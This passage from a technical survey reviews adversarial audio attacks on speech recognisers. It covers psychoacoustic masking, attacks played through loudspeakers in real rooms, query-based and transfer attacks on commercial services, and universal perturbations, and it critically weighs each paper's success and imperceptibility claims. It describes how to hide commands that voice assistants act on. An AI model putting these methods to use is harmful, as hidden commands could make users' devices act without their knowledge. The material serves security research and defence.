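The tolerance made a large difference. Without thresholds, Schönherr and colleagues got a word error rate of 1.4% against the target text. Thresholds with a 20 dB tolerance raised it to 64%. The researchers lowered it to 36% by first matching each sound of the target to the parts of the recording that suited it best, instead of spacing the sounds evenly. With no tolerance, the rate was 138% after 500 steps.

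The headline success rate of 98% comes from speech clips with a tolerance of 40 dB and up to 5,000 steps. Forty decibels is a very loose limit, a factor of 100 in amplitude, but the attack used little of it. After 500 steps, the average excess over the threshold was 6.5 dB, compared with 10.1 dB when the attack ignored the thresholds.

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser from Google, so $\ell_{\text{net}}$ is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target tokens, each given the ones before it. They first searched for a perturbation with a low peak, then removed the limit on its peak and added the masking penalty, because a large perturbation proved very hard to push under the masking threshold. They paired 1,000 audiobook recordings with 1,000 unrelated sentences of similar length. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as intended,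 although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered ones perfectly.

### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether people could understand the clips. They asked 22 listeners, none of them native English speakers, to transcribe 21 clips over headphones in a soundproofed room. Nine clips were originals, nine were attacks at three tolerance settings, and three contained only the perturbation. The listeners got 12.59% of words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the attacks, and nobody recognised any speech in the isolated perturbations. This shows that the command was hidden and the original speech stayed clear, though listeners could still have heard added noise.

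In their second test, thirty people, three of whom they later excluded, rated the sound quality of versions of nine clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100 against the original. The version without hearing thresholds came last for every clip, so masking helped, but listeners still usually rated the original above the masked attacks. The attacks often scored about as high as the original for only one clip, of birdsong, so the abstract's description of them as "barely distinguishable" from the original signal fits only that clip.

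Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person answered one of three questions about 20 sets of clips. They wore headphones and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

| Question and answer | Unaltered speech | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: heard noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Original and altered clip: chose the original as more natural | 50% expected by guessing | 82% | 66% |
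| Original and second clip: called them identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |

People who heard a masked clip by itself reported noise about as often as they did for clean speech. When they could compare it with the original, they could sometimes tell the two apart. An attacker's victim would rarely have the original, so the test without it is the most relevant. Based on that test, Qin and colleagues have good evidence for calling the perturbation effectively imperceptible, as long as it reaches the recogniser as a file.

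### Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones

Besides the echoes and background noise of the room, an attack played aloud has to survive small loudspeakers and microphones, which weaken or cut off some frequencies. Engineers describe the echoes with a room impulse response $h$, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. The recording of any other sound is the convolution of that sound with $h$:

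$$(h * x)(n) = \sum_m h(m)\,x(n-m)$$

Each sample of the recording is a sum of the current sample and earlier ones, weighted by how strongly the room returns them.

A single echo can disrupt a delicate perturbation. For example, a microphone might pick up the direct sound and then, 10 milliseconds later, an echo with half the amplitude that has travelled 3.4 metres further. At 100 Hz the echo arrives one cycle late and reinforces the direct sound, giving 1.5 times its amplitude. At 150 Hz it arrives one and a half cycles late and cancels half of the direct sound. This pattern repeats every 100 Hz, so the relative strength of nearby frequencies in the perturbation can change by up to a factor of three. A real room produces many echoes, and moving the microphone changes their delays and therefore the whole pattern.

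An attacker who doesn't know the room can compute a perturbation that works on average over many rooms. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It comes from work on images by Athalye and colleagues, who printed a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost any angle. For sound, the objective becomes

$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H},\; w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[\ell\big(h * (x+\delta) + w,\; t\big)\big] \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{size}(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

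where $\mathcal{H}$ is a collection of room impulse responses and $w$ is random noise. Nobody can calculate this average exactly, so the attack draws one or more rooms at each step and follows the gradient for those. Over thousands of steps, changes that help in one room and hurt in others tend to cancel out, while changes that help in most rooms build up.

Qin and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They generated 1,000 random rooms for optimisation and 100 more for testing, and attacked 100 recordings. Carlini and Wagner's attack and their own masked attack both failed every time in the simulated test rooms. Optimising over rooms, with a somewhat higher cap on the perturbation's peak, raised the success rate to 63%. The echoes also reduced the recogniser's share of perfect transcripts on ordinary speech to 31%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not work when played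 over the air.

### Attacks played in real rooms

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid spoken commands for Kaldi in pop songs. They adjusted each song until Kaldi's network produced the same sequence of speech-sound states for it as for a recording of the command. To help the commands survive playback, they added random noise at each step, but they did not model echoes. In their experience, the loudspeaker's electronic noise and the distortion in the receiving device interfered with the attack more than background noise did in a normal room.

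Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech and modelled more of the playback path. They used 615 impulse responses recorded in real places, added noise, and confined the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, attacked Kaldi again, using simulated rooms of random size, between 2 and 15 metres long, with reverberation times of up to one second.

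| Attack | Playback | Success | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.5 m, meeting room of 16 × 8 × 4 m, three loudspeakers | 60–96% for two commands | 1.3–1.7 dB |
| Yakura and Sakuma | About 0.5 m, meeting room; also by FM radio | 10 of 10 plays on each route, for six selected examples | 0.2–13.4 dB |
| Schönherr and colleagues, *Imperio*, without masking | About 3 m, laboratory of 8 × 7 × 2.8 m | 5 of 20 examples | 7.6 dB, averaged over short segments |

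The success rates do not measure the same thing. When Yuan and colleagues fed their songs directly into Kaldi, they counted the share of the command's words that Kaldi recognized correctly. If they used the same definition for playback, a 96% success rate does not mean that 96% of the plays produced a complete command. Success also depended heavily on the loudspeaker. One command scored 96% from a portable speaker and 60% from a laptop.

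Yakura and Sakuma required an exact match, but their target phrases were only two or three words long, and they chose their examples by playing them. For each pairing of a clip and a target phrase, they saved 500 versions from different stages of the optimisation and played each one ten times, which took more than 18 hours. They reported the quietest version that never failed through the loudspeaker or the radio. Some of those perfect scores may be luck. A version that works four times out of five has about a 1% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so among a hundred such versions one would probably look perfect. An attacker could select examples in the same way, but would need a similar room.

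They also measured how much each part of the simulation contributed. Limiting the frequencies and adding noise were enough for a working attack on the phrase "hello world", but the perturbation then had more energy than the music, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about −4 dB. Adding the impulse responses, which model echoes, raised the ratio to 9.3 dB for a cello piece and 11.8 dB for a pop song, an improvement of at least 13 dB.

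*Imperio* has the most varied tests and the lowest success rates. Schönherr and colleagues computed 20 examples per condition, discarded those too distorted to play, and played the rest five times each. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of the 20 produced the exact target transcription. One example worked in the office even with the loudspeaker outside the open door. The researchers point out that an attacker needs only one good example and can compute many.

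They also report that examples made for random rooms worked better than examples tailored to the laboratory. On speech clips, the random-room examples had a word error rate of 42%, compared with 65% for the tailored ones. But across speech, music and birdsong, each method had 6 exact successes out of 60. It is safer to conclude that knowing the room gave the attacker little advantage.

People noticed these attacks but could not make out the commands. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 204 people online, and on average 65% heard something abnormal in the songs prepared for playback. Nobody identified a word of the command. The survey asked each person to listen to 26 clips of about 20 seconds, which add up to nearly nine minutes, but it took only five to six minutes, so many participants can't have heard every clip in full.

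Yakura and Sakuma played each of their six examples to 25 people. Between 32% and 56% of them heard something abnormal, depending on the example, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the examples as "almost unnoticeable". Some of those reports may have been false alarms, but the test included no unaltered music, so the number is unknown. No one wrote down the target phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice. When they saw a list of eight phrases, at most two of the 25 picked the right one.

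### Inaudible and played aloud

Combining the two techniques weakens both considerably. Qin and colleagues added the masking penalty to the examples that had survived simulated rooms. They could make 81% of these less audible without losing the robustness, but the success rate in the test rooms dropped from 63% to about 50%. Listeners still reported noise in 83% of the combined examples, compared with 100% of the robust examples without masking and 6% of the clean recordings. When they heard an example next to its original, 89% could identify the original. The strong result of the first listening test therefore does not carry over to attacks built for rooms, even simulated ones.

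Szurley and Kolter played their attacks aloud in an anechoic chamber and described them as "virtually imperceptible". The chamber's lining absorbs echoes, which are the main obstacle to an attack surviving playback. Their best result came from two loudspeakers about 15 centimetres from the microphone, one playing the speech and the other the perturbation. With a language model to correct spelling, DeepSpeech produced the exact target in three of four trials. Szurley and Kolter gave quality scores for the attacks on files but not for the versions they played.

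*Imperio* comes closer to a realistic test. When Schönherr and colleagues applied their hearing thresholds to the attack in the laboratory, successes fell from 5 of 20 to none. When they simulated a longer tail of echoes, 2 of 20 succeeded both with and without the thresholds, although the thresholds raised the word error rate from 33% to 70%. So some masked examples did work in an ordinary room, but their perturbations were still audible, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 5.5 dB. Schönherr and colleagues described the audible part as unstructured noise but ran no listening test on these examples.

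In 2026, Protopopov attacked a CTC version of Wav2Vec2, a more recent open recogniser. He combined a masking penalty with more than 700 simulated rooms, each with a sofa and a curtain, and also varied the timing and limited the frequencies. He played the attack from a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop. The best version produced the exact target in 4 of 10 plays, with 9% of words wrong on average. Without the simulated rooms, no play succeeded and more than 85% of the words were wrong.

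That success rate comes from ten plays of one recording, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Protopopov gives no distance or signal-to-noise ratio and did not run a formal listening test, but he reports that the attack still sounded like noise. He had planned to raise the weight of the masking penalty from 0 to 1, but the versions he played had a weight of 0.15. Above that weight, the number of steps required grew roughly exponentially, and 10,000 steps took two days.

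To his surprise, the attack worked better with the masking penalty. Without it, the attack never succeeded in ten plays. The gain may have come from extra optimisation rather than from masking. His program raised the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the masked version ran for 11.5 hours and the other for one hour.

None of these studies played an attack in an ordinary room and then showed with a listening test that people could not hear it. Other papers have made stronger claims. In the subtitle of *Metamorph*, their 2020 paper on attacking DeepSpeech, Chen and colleagues claim "inaudible commands" over the air. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) combines random room responses with methods for hiding the perturbation. Protopopov cites the 2023 attack as working over the air but does not accept that it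 is truly imperceptible.

Masked perturbations may be hard to preserve in playback because they consist largely of faint sounds close to louder ones, and background noise can cover the faint sounds before they reach the microphone. Making them louder than the noise may also make them audible to listeners.

An attacker may be able to tolerate some audible noise. About 40% of the people in Yuan and colleagues' survey attributed what they heard to the loudspeaker or poor radio reception, and only 2% thought it came from the song. In Yakura and Sakuma's test, listeners compared the sound to birds in the background or a bad Skype call. These listeners had been asked to listen for faults, and someone with the radio on at home would probably pay less attention.

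## Attacking recognisers without access to their parameters

An attacker who wants a commercial recogniser to output a chosen sentence usually can't compute gradients, because the company keeps the model's parameters secret. Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to send the recogniser many slightly different sounds and use its responses to work out which changes help. The other is to compute the attack on a substitute model with known parameters and hope that it transfers to the target. By 2021 the first approach worked well but took thousands of queries per example, and researchers openly disagreed about whether targeted attacks transfer.

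### Searching with repeated queries

If a recogniser returns scores, an attacker can use them to calculate the loss $L$ for the target text and then estimate its gradient by trial. The attacker changes one audio sample $x_i$ by a small amount $h$ and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a waveform that is 1 at sample $i$ and 0 everywhere else. For a one-second clip with 16,000 samples, a full estimate takes 16,001 queries and can be used for only one step. The 5,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed would take about 80 million queries, so a practical attack must use far fewer.

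Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, did without gradients and used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. They thought that a recogniser's feature extraction stage could not be differentiated efficiently, though Carlini and Wagner did so the same year. The search starts with a population of copies of the recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. Each copy gets a fitness score $s_i$ based on the probability that the model gives to the target word. The chance that a copy becomes a parent of the next generation is

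$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where a lower $T$ favours the best copies more strongly. Suppose the recording is of "yes", the target is "no", and three copies have scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. With $T = 0.05$, their chances are 13%, 23% and 64%. Each child combines samples from two parents, and the algorithm occasionally adds new random noise. The search ends when the model outputs "no" or after 500 generations.

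Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small network that sorts one-second clips into single words such as "yes", "stop" and "left". For each of 500 clips, they tried to make the network output each of nine other words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. They restricted the noise to the lower 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample changed by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,768.

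They also asked 23 people to label 1,500 clips from successful attacks. The listeners chose the original word for 89% of the clips, the attacker's word for 0.6% and something else for the rest. Without a figure for unaltered clips, it is unclear how many of these errors the noise caused. The test also didn't measure whether people noticed the noise.

A model that picks from a fixed list, as an image classifier does, is much easier to attack than one that produces open transcription. Taori and colleagues attacked open transcription by combining a genetic algorithm with gradient estimation. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that this attack needed about 300,000 queries and succeeded about 40% of the time. A later method, SGEA, which estimates the gradient selectively, still needed about 100,000 queries.

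Commercial services may return only a text and a confidence score. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used these scores in *Devil's Whisper*, an attack that combines querying the service with transferring attacks from a substitute model. They built a local model to approximate the service, but attacks computed on it alone rarely transferred. Adding a large open-source recogniser as a second substitute improved transfer. They attacked transcription services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as devices such as Google Home and Amazon Echo.

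The *Devil's Whisper* website says the clips sound like normal music. It also advises readers to test them on people who don't know the hidden commands, because knowing the commands makes them easier to hear. The same effect had skewed the selection of clips for *Hidden Voice Commands*.

Occam, an attack from 2021, needs only the recogniser's final text. It splits the search over thousands of audio samples into smaller problems and solves them jointly using an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm. When Fang and colleagues ran it against four commercial services, it produced all ten target commands on each of them but used 30,000 queries, which would take more than eight hours at one query per second.

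| Attack | What the recogniser returns | Approximate queries | Approximate success on files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Scores for possible outputs | 300,000 | 40% |
| SGEA | Scores for possible outputs | 100,000 | 100% |
| *Devil's Whisper* | Text and a confidence score | 1,500 | 60% |
| Occam | Text only | 10,000 | 100% |

These figures come from a summary of earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival attack. The attacks also targeted different systems, so the table gives only a rough idea of how many queries each one needs. *Devil's Whisper* probably needs so few because it develops its adversarial audio mostly on substitute models.

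### An untargeted attack that transfers

Transfer is much easier if the attacker only wants the transcript to be wrong. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues considered a dissident whose government automatically transcribes phone calls. The dissident can't query the government's recogniser, but any incorrect transcript will do. The title refers to a recogniser that transcribed an altered "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

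The attack removes sound instead of adding a perturbation computed from a model. It splits a word into components, for example its frequencies, discards the weakest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. It then discards more if the recogniser still gets the word right, or puts some back if it doesn't. This search takes at most 15 queries per word. The researchers hypothesise that recognisers rely on faint parts of speech that people don't need.

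Altering a single speech sound, on average 31 milliseconds long, could ruin the transcription of a sentence. Facebook's Wit service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope" after such a change. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds when the attack removed frequencies.

The researchers estimated how well the attack transfers from how much distortion each recogniser tolerated. For recognisers $f$ and $g$, the estimate is

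$$P(f \to g) = \frac{\text{number of examples for } f \text{ with distortion of at least } \bar{d}_g}{\text{number of examples for } f}$$

where $\bar{d}_g$ is the average distortion of successful examples against $g$. Examples made for Google's telephone model, which tolerated the most distortion, had an estimated 87% chance of working on DeepSpeech. In the other direction, the estimate was 3%. These are not measured success rates. The calculation assumes that only the amount of distortion matters, while two recognisers could depend on different parts of the sound.

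People understood the altered speech fairly well. In a telephone test, 61 participants transcribed unaltered passages with an average accuracy of 98% and altered ones with 90%. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.024), but they used a threshold of 0.01. The difference would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, so the attack probably made speech slightly harder to understand.

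Different recognisers extract similar features from sound, which helps an attack of this kind transfer from one to another. It also helps that any error counts as a success, so two recognisers can get the same distorted word wrong in different ways. A targeted attack has to make both output the same sentence.

### The dispute over targeted transfer

Researchers had found that attacks on one image classifier often fool others, even those with different designs. In the appendix to their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues tested whether the same holds for speech. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and other chance elements of training. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to target 11 phrases, such as "open the door".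 This produced 17,243 examples that worked on the model they were made for.

None of the adversarial examples transferred to another copy, and the target phrase was not among the other copies' ten most probable transcripts. The researchers then also trained the models with the same seed, but still nothing transferred. They repeated the experiment with projected gradient descent, an attack that can push an example well past the point where the transcript first changes. They expected these high-confidence examples to transfer better, but all 239,968 failed to transfer.

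Transfer did occur when the target was almost the same as the original transcript. The researchers used the model's second choice of transcript as the target, which might be "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Of these examples, 6.5% transferred with a quiet perturbation and 40% with a louder one. For the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%.

Abdullah and colleagues blamed the failure of attacks to transfer on tiny random differences in graphics processors' calculations, which lead even identically configured training runs to different models. These differences are not enough to explain the failure, because researchers train image classifiers on the same kind of hardware, and attacks on those do transfer. The survey also suggests that an inherent property of speech recognisers is responsible, but does not identify it.

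Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disagreed. They suspected that the failed examples were too closely fitted to one model and contained only weak traces of the target phrase. They used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech but added noise and frequency limits during optimisation, as Yakura and Sakuma had done to make attacks still work after playback. They hid ten phrases in two-second song clips and submitted the successful examples to two newer versions of DeepSpeech and to Microsoft's transcription service.

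Five of the ten phrases transferred:

| Target phrase | Examples that worked on the original DeepSpeech | Also worked on the next version | Also worked on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The last two rows are surprising because the examples failed on a newer version of the same recogniser but often worked on an unrelated commercial one. In this small test, similarity between models was therefore a poor predictor of transfer. For some of the other phrases, the recognisers transcribed fragments such as "to my home".

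The success criterion was lenient, since the target phrase could appear anywhere among Microsoft's five most probable transcripts or DeepSpeech's ten, while a voice assistant would normally act on the first. This leniency can't explain the disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues also searched the top ten and found nothing.

Loudness is a more likely explanation. The signal-to-noise ratios in the 2021 test ranged from about 4 to 12 dB, so the perturbations had between 6% and 41% of the music's energy. Another difference is that Abdullah and colleagues altered speech instead of music, so their perturbations had to suppress the spoken words as well as produce new ones. Together, the two studies suggest that an ordinary optimised perturbation fits one model too closely to transfer to other models, while a loud one that can withstand noise sometimes transfers.

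The timing of the target word may also affect whether an attack transfers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that an attack can make DeepSpeech transcribe about 120 milliseconds of sound as "weather", far less time than a person needs to say the word. The features of such a compressed word differ greatly from those of normal speech, so another recogniser is unlikely to transcribe it as "weather". In the 2021 tests, attacks transferred best on two-second clips, where the word's timing was closer to that of synthetic speech than it was in four-second clips.

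### Recognisers that share pretraining

Both surveys computed most of their attacks on DeepSpeech, which learns only from transcribed recordings. Many newer recognisers begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from a large amount of untranscribed speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound. Developers then train them further on a smaller set of transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks transfer between such models. Hadi Abdullah had also led the sceptical 2020 survey.

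They altered 85 audiobook recordings, optimising each perturbation on two recognisers at once, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They kept the version of each perturbation that brought a third model's output closest to the target, then tested the resulting examples on 12 other recognisers. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB, which means the perturbations had about a thousandth of the energy of the speech. They were far quieter than the perturbations in the 2021 survey.

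| Recognisers tested | Targeted score | Untargeted score |
|---|---|---|
| Six with self-supervised pretraining on the same kind of audiobook data | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two with self-supervised pretraining on partly or wholly different data | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The targeted score is one minus the word error rate against the target text, with negative values set to zero. A recogniser that gets five of a target's ten words wrong scores 50%, so an attack can reach that score while producing few or no complete target sentences. The lowest scores may reflect little more than common words that the recogniser's output happens to share with the target. The attack scored only 87% and 88% even on the two models used to optimise it.

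The 12 recognisers differed in many ways besides pretraining. For a fairer comparison, Olivier and colleagues trained two versions of Wav2Vec2 without pretraining and measured the percentage of the target's characters that appeared in the transcriptions. Attacks computed on pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech scored between 25% and 47% on models with different pretraining, and at most 11% on models without pretraining. Attacks computed on models without pretraining scored below 4% on the pretrained ones.

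The models without pretraining were also less accurate on ordinary speech, which could have affected the result. Olivier and colleagues therefore included pretrained models that had learned from only one or ten hours of transcribed speech and were about as inaccurate or worse. Attacks from other models still transferred to these, with scores of about 37% to 43%. But attacks computed on the weaker models generally transferred poorly to models with different pretraining. Pretraining seems necessary but not sufficient for this kind of transfer.

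Olivier and colleagues argue that a targeted attack transfers only if both models respond to largely the same features of the sound, and that self-supervised training leads different models to learn similar features. The scores were higher still, from 43% to 81%, between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The researchers don't count these cases as real transfer, but such cases may matter a great deal in practice, because a company that builds a product on a public network gives attackers a close substitute for its own model.

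### Targeted attacks without queries

Fang and colleagues went further in 2024 with ZQ-Attack. They report success on every recogniser they tested without sending it a single query while computing the attack. Their ideal objective is

$$\underset{\delta}{\text{maximise}}\;\; \Pr_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\big[f(x+\delta)=t\big]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of recognisers that the attacker can't access. The attacker has no way to calculate this probability and instead optimises the perturbation on several open recognisers. Fang and colleagues used four, two of them based on convolutional networks and two on transformers, and kept an example only if all four wrote the command.

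The perturbation starts as a synthetic voice speaking the command, at the lowest volume at which the four models still recognise it within a song. The optimiser then refines it, with a cap that allows larger changes where the song is louder. This starting point probably explains much of the attack's success. Even with a single substitute model, the attack worked for 81% of the command and recogniser pairs, whereas Abdullah and colleagues' attacks, which didn't start from a spoken command, never transferred a phrase of this kind. The rate rose to 99% with two models and 100% with four.

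| Target | Commands that succeeded | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four online transcription services | 10 of 10 on each | 21.9 dB |
| 16 open recognisers | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Two voice assistants, played aloud | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

Carlini and Wagner's attack produced no commands on the four services. ZQ-Attack again succeeded every time on 20 additional commands.

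The 100% figures mean that, for every command, at least one of the examples made for it produced exactly the right text. For the voice assistants, Fang and colleagues made ten examples per command and played each one up to three times. If every play had only a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, 30 plays would still produce at least one success 96% of the time. The actual success rate was much higher. On average, 6.6 of the ten examples worked, so an attacker who picked one at random and played it up to three times could expect it to work about two times in three. The loudspeaker stood about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office.

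This way of counting also weakens the claim that the attack needs no queries. An attacker can compute the examples without contacting the recogniser, but has to try them on it to find out which ones work. In the test with 20 commands, the signal-to-noise ratio for the same command often differs between services, so the reported figures seem to describe different examples, chosen for each service from those that had worked on it.

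Ten of the 16 open recognisers are larger versions of the four models that Fang and colleagues used to compute the attack, so the other six are better evidence of transfer between designs. Four of those six are versions of Whisper. The attack produced all ten commands on each of them, and also on the newer Whisper large-v3.

ZQ-Attack's examples were audible, though people seldom understood them. Fang and colleagues played 38 people ten ordinary songs and ten examples from each of three attacks, first through a laptop speaker and then through noise-cancelling headphones. The third attack, KENKU, optimises a sound to match the acoustic features of the command and needs a few queries for adjustments. Listeners who heard speech in the background tried to write it down, then got a second chance.

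| Sound and equipment | Heard as normal | Heard as noisy | Heard background speech | Recognised the command after two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary songs, speaker | 93% | 7% | 0% | – |
| ZQ-Attack, speaker | 13% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| ZQ-Attack, headphones | 6% | 48% | 46% | 23% |
| Occam, speaker | 5% | 16% | 79% | 36% |
| Occam, headphones | 2% | 3% | 95% | 55% |
| KENKU, speaker | 0% | 6% | 94% | 64% |
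| KENKU, headphones | 0% | 2% | 98% | 70% |

ZQ-Attack hides the command much better than the other two, but "imperceptible" is inaccurate, because 87% of responses identified the sound as abnormal when it was played through a laptop speaker. The headphone results may overstate how easily a first-time listener would notice the speech, because the participants had already heard every clip once. Still, people recognised nearly a quarter of the commands, which suggests that some of the original spoken command remains after optimisation. In those cases, the recogniser may be picking up quiet speech that most people miss under the music.

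Results against commercial services also go out of date quickly. When Fang and colleagues tested KENKU on four services, it had no success on one of them. They suspect the company had updated its recogniser since KENKU was published.

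## Short sounds that work on any utterance, and attacks on Whisper

Most attacks on speech recognisers start from a finished recording. The attacker optimises a perturbation for minutes or hours to fit that recording sample by sample. This doesn't work on live speech, because the attacker doesn't know the next words, can't finish optimising before they are spoken, and can't start the perturbation at exactly the right sample. An attack on live speech has to be prepared beforehand, so it must work on speech the attacker has never heard.

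### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that works on many recordings. To compute one, the attacker collects training recordings $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(J)}$ and solves

$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell\big(x^{(j)}+\delta,\; t\big) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{size}(\delta) \le \epsilon$$

The attacker uses the same $\delta$ and target text $t$ for every recording. As with optimising over many rooms, this favours changes that help with most of the recordings. The perturbation could still work only on the training recordings, so researchers test it on others. An untargeted attack has no $t$, so the attacker instead increases the loss for each recording's correct transcript.

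In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) computed an untargeted perturbation for DeepSpeech. Their method goes through 5,000 recordings one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to garble a recording, the method searches for a small addition that garbles it, adds it to the perturbation and clips the result to the permitted peak. A recording counts as garbled if the number of character edits needed to turn the old transcript into the new one is more than half the old transcript's length. For "lock the door", that means at least seven edits.

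When its peak was 32 dB below that of the speech, the perturbation garbled 89% of recordings that the researchers had not used to compute it, about the same as for the training recordings. At −42 dB, it garbled 56%. On a recogniser with a different design, based on WaveNet, it garbled 63% of recordings at −30 dB and 27% at −38 dB. Random noise of the same loudness did much less damage to DeepSpeech, but Neekhara and colleagues don't give this comparison for the WaveNet model, so part of the 63% may be due to ordinary sensitivity to noise.

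This perturbation was about nine seconds long and had to start together with the recording. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvPulse*, shortened theirs to less than a second and let it start at any time. They included a varying delay $\tau$ in the optimisation, which in the notation above gives

$$\underset{\delta}{\text{minimise}}\;\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\ell\big(x^{(j)}+\mathrm{shift}_\tau(\delta),\; t\big)\Big]$$

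The attack was targeted and worked through a loudspeaker, with an average success rate of over 89.6% indoors and 76.0% in vehicles with loud engine and road noise.

However, Li and colleagues tested it only on systems that choose from a fixed list of speakers or of ten command words. Abdoli and Koerich (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, had already reported targeted success rates above 85% on audio classifiers. Such a system gives one label to the whole clip, so a brief sound only has to change that label to the attacker's choice. A recogniser that isn't limited to a fixed list would also transcribe the words spoken before and after the sound.

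Two papers from 2021 extended targeted universal attacks to open transcription. *Towards targeted audio-agnostic adversarial attacks to end-to-end ASR models* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2021) found perturbations that made encoder-decoder, transducer and CTC models output a given text for utterances not used in the optimisation. *Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2021) pursued the same goal. When a later group ran this second method as a baseline, the signal-to-noise ratio was −21.8 dB, so the perturbation had about 150 times as much energy as the speech. Both attacks still had to play over the whole utterance.

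### Ordinary noise and chosen noise

Whisper handles background noise and unfamiliar kinds of recordings unusually well because it was trained on a very large and varied collection of speech. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether it also resists noise chosen by an attacker. They attacked all nine versions available at the time, with full access to the parameters and a separate perturbation for each recording. For comparison, they attacked a SpeechBrain model of similar design trained on far less speech.

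The untargeted attack maximised the loss for the correct transcripts of 75 audiobook recordings. The targeted attack was meant to get 17 recordings transcribed as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The table shows some of the models. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB has as much energy as the speech, while the adversarial noise at 40 dB has a ten-thousandth as much.

| Model | Word error rate, clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | Chosen noise, 40 dB | Target sentence produced | Average signal-to-noise ratio of the targeted attack |
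|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 of 17 | 37.0 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper medium, English only | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

Whisper small is about as large as the SpeechBrain model and about as accurate on clean speech. It makes far fewer errors than that model in white noise, but only slightly fewer under the untargeted attack. Whisper's training therefore made it more robust to ordinary noise but did little to protect it from adversarial noise. Larger Whisper models handle both kinds of noise better than small ones, but even the large model gets a third of the words wrong when the adversarial noise is 10,000 times weaker than the speech.

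A rough calculation explains how the two kinds of robustness can come apart. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the audio samples. An attacker can point $\delta$ in the same direction as $g$, which gives a change of $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$. White noise points in a random direction, and in a recording with $n$ samples its typical effect is only

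$$|g \cdot \delta| \approx \frac{\|g\|\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Five seconds of audio contain 80,000 samples, so in a linear model random noise needs about 283 times the amplitude of an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect, a difference of 49 dB. Real recognisers aren't linear for changes this large, but the gap measured for Whisper large is similar, at about 40 dB. Training on varied data can make a model tolerate typical noise while leaving it almost as vulnerable to the worst perturbation as before.

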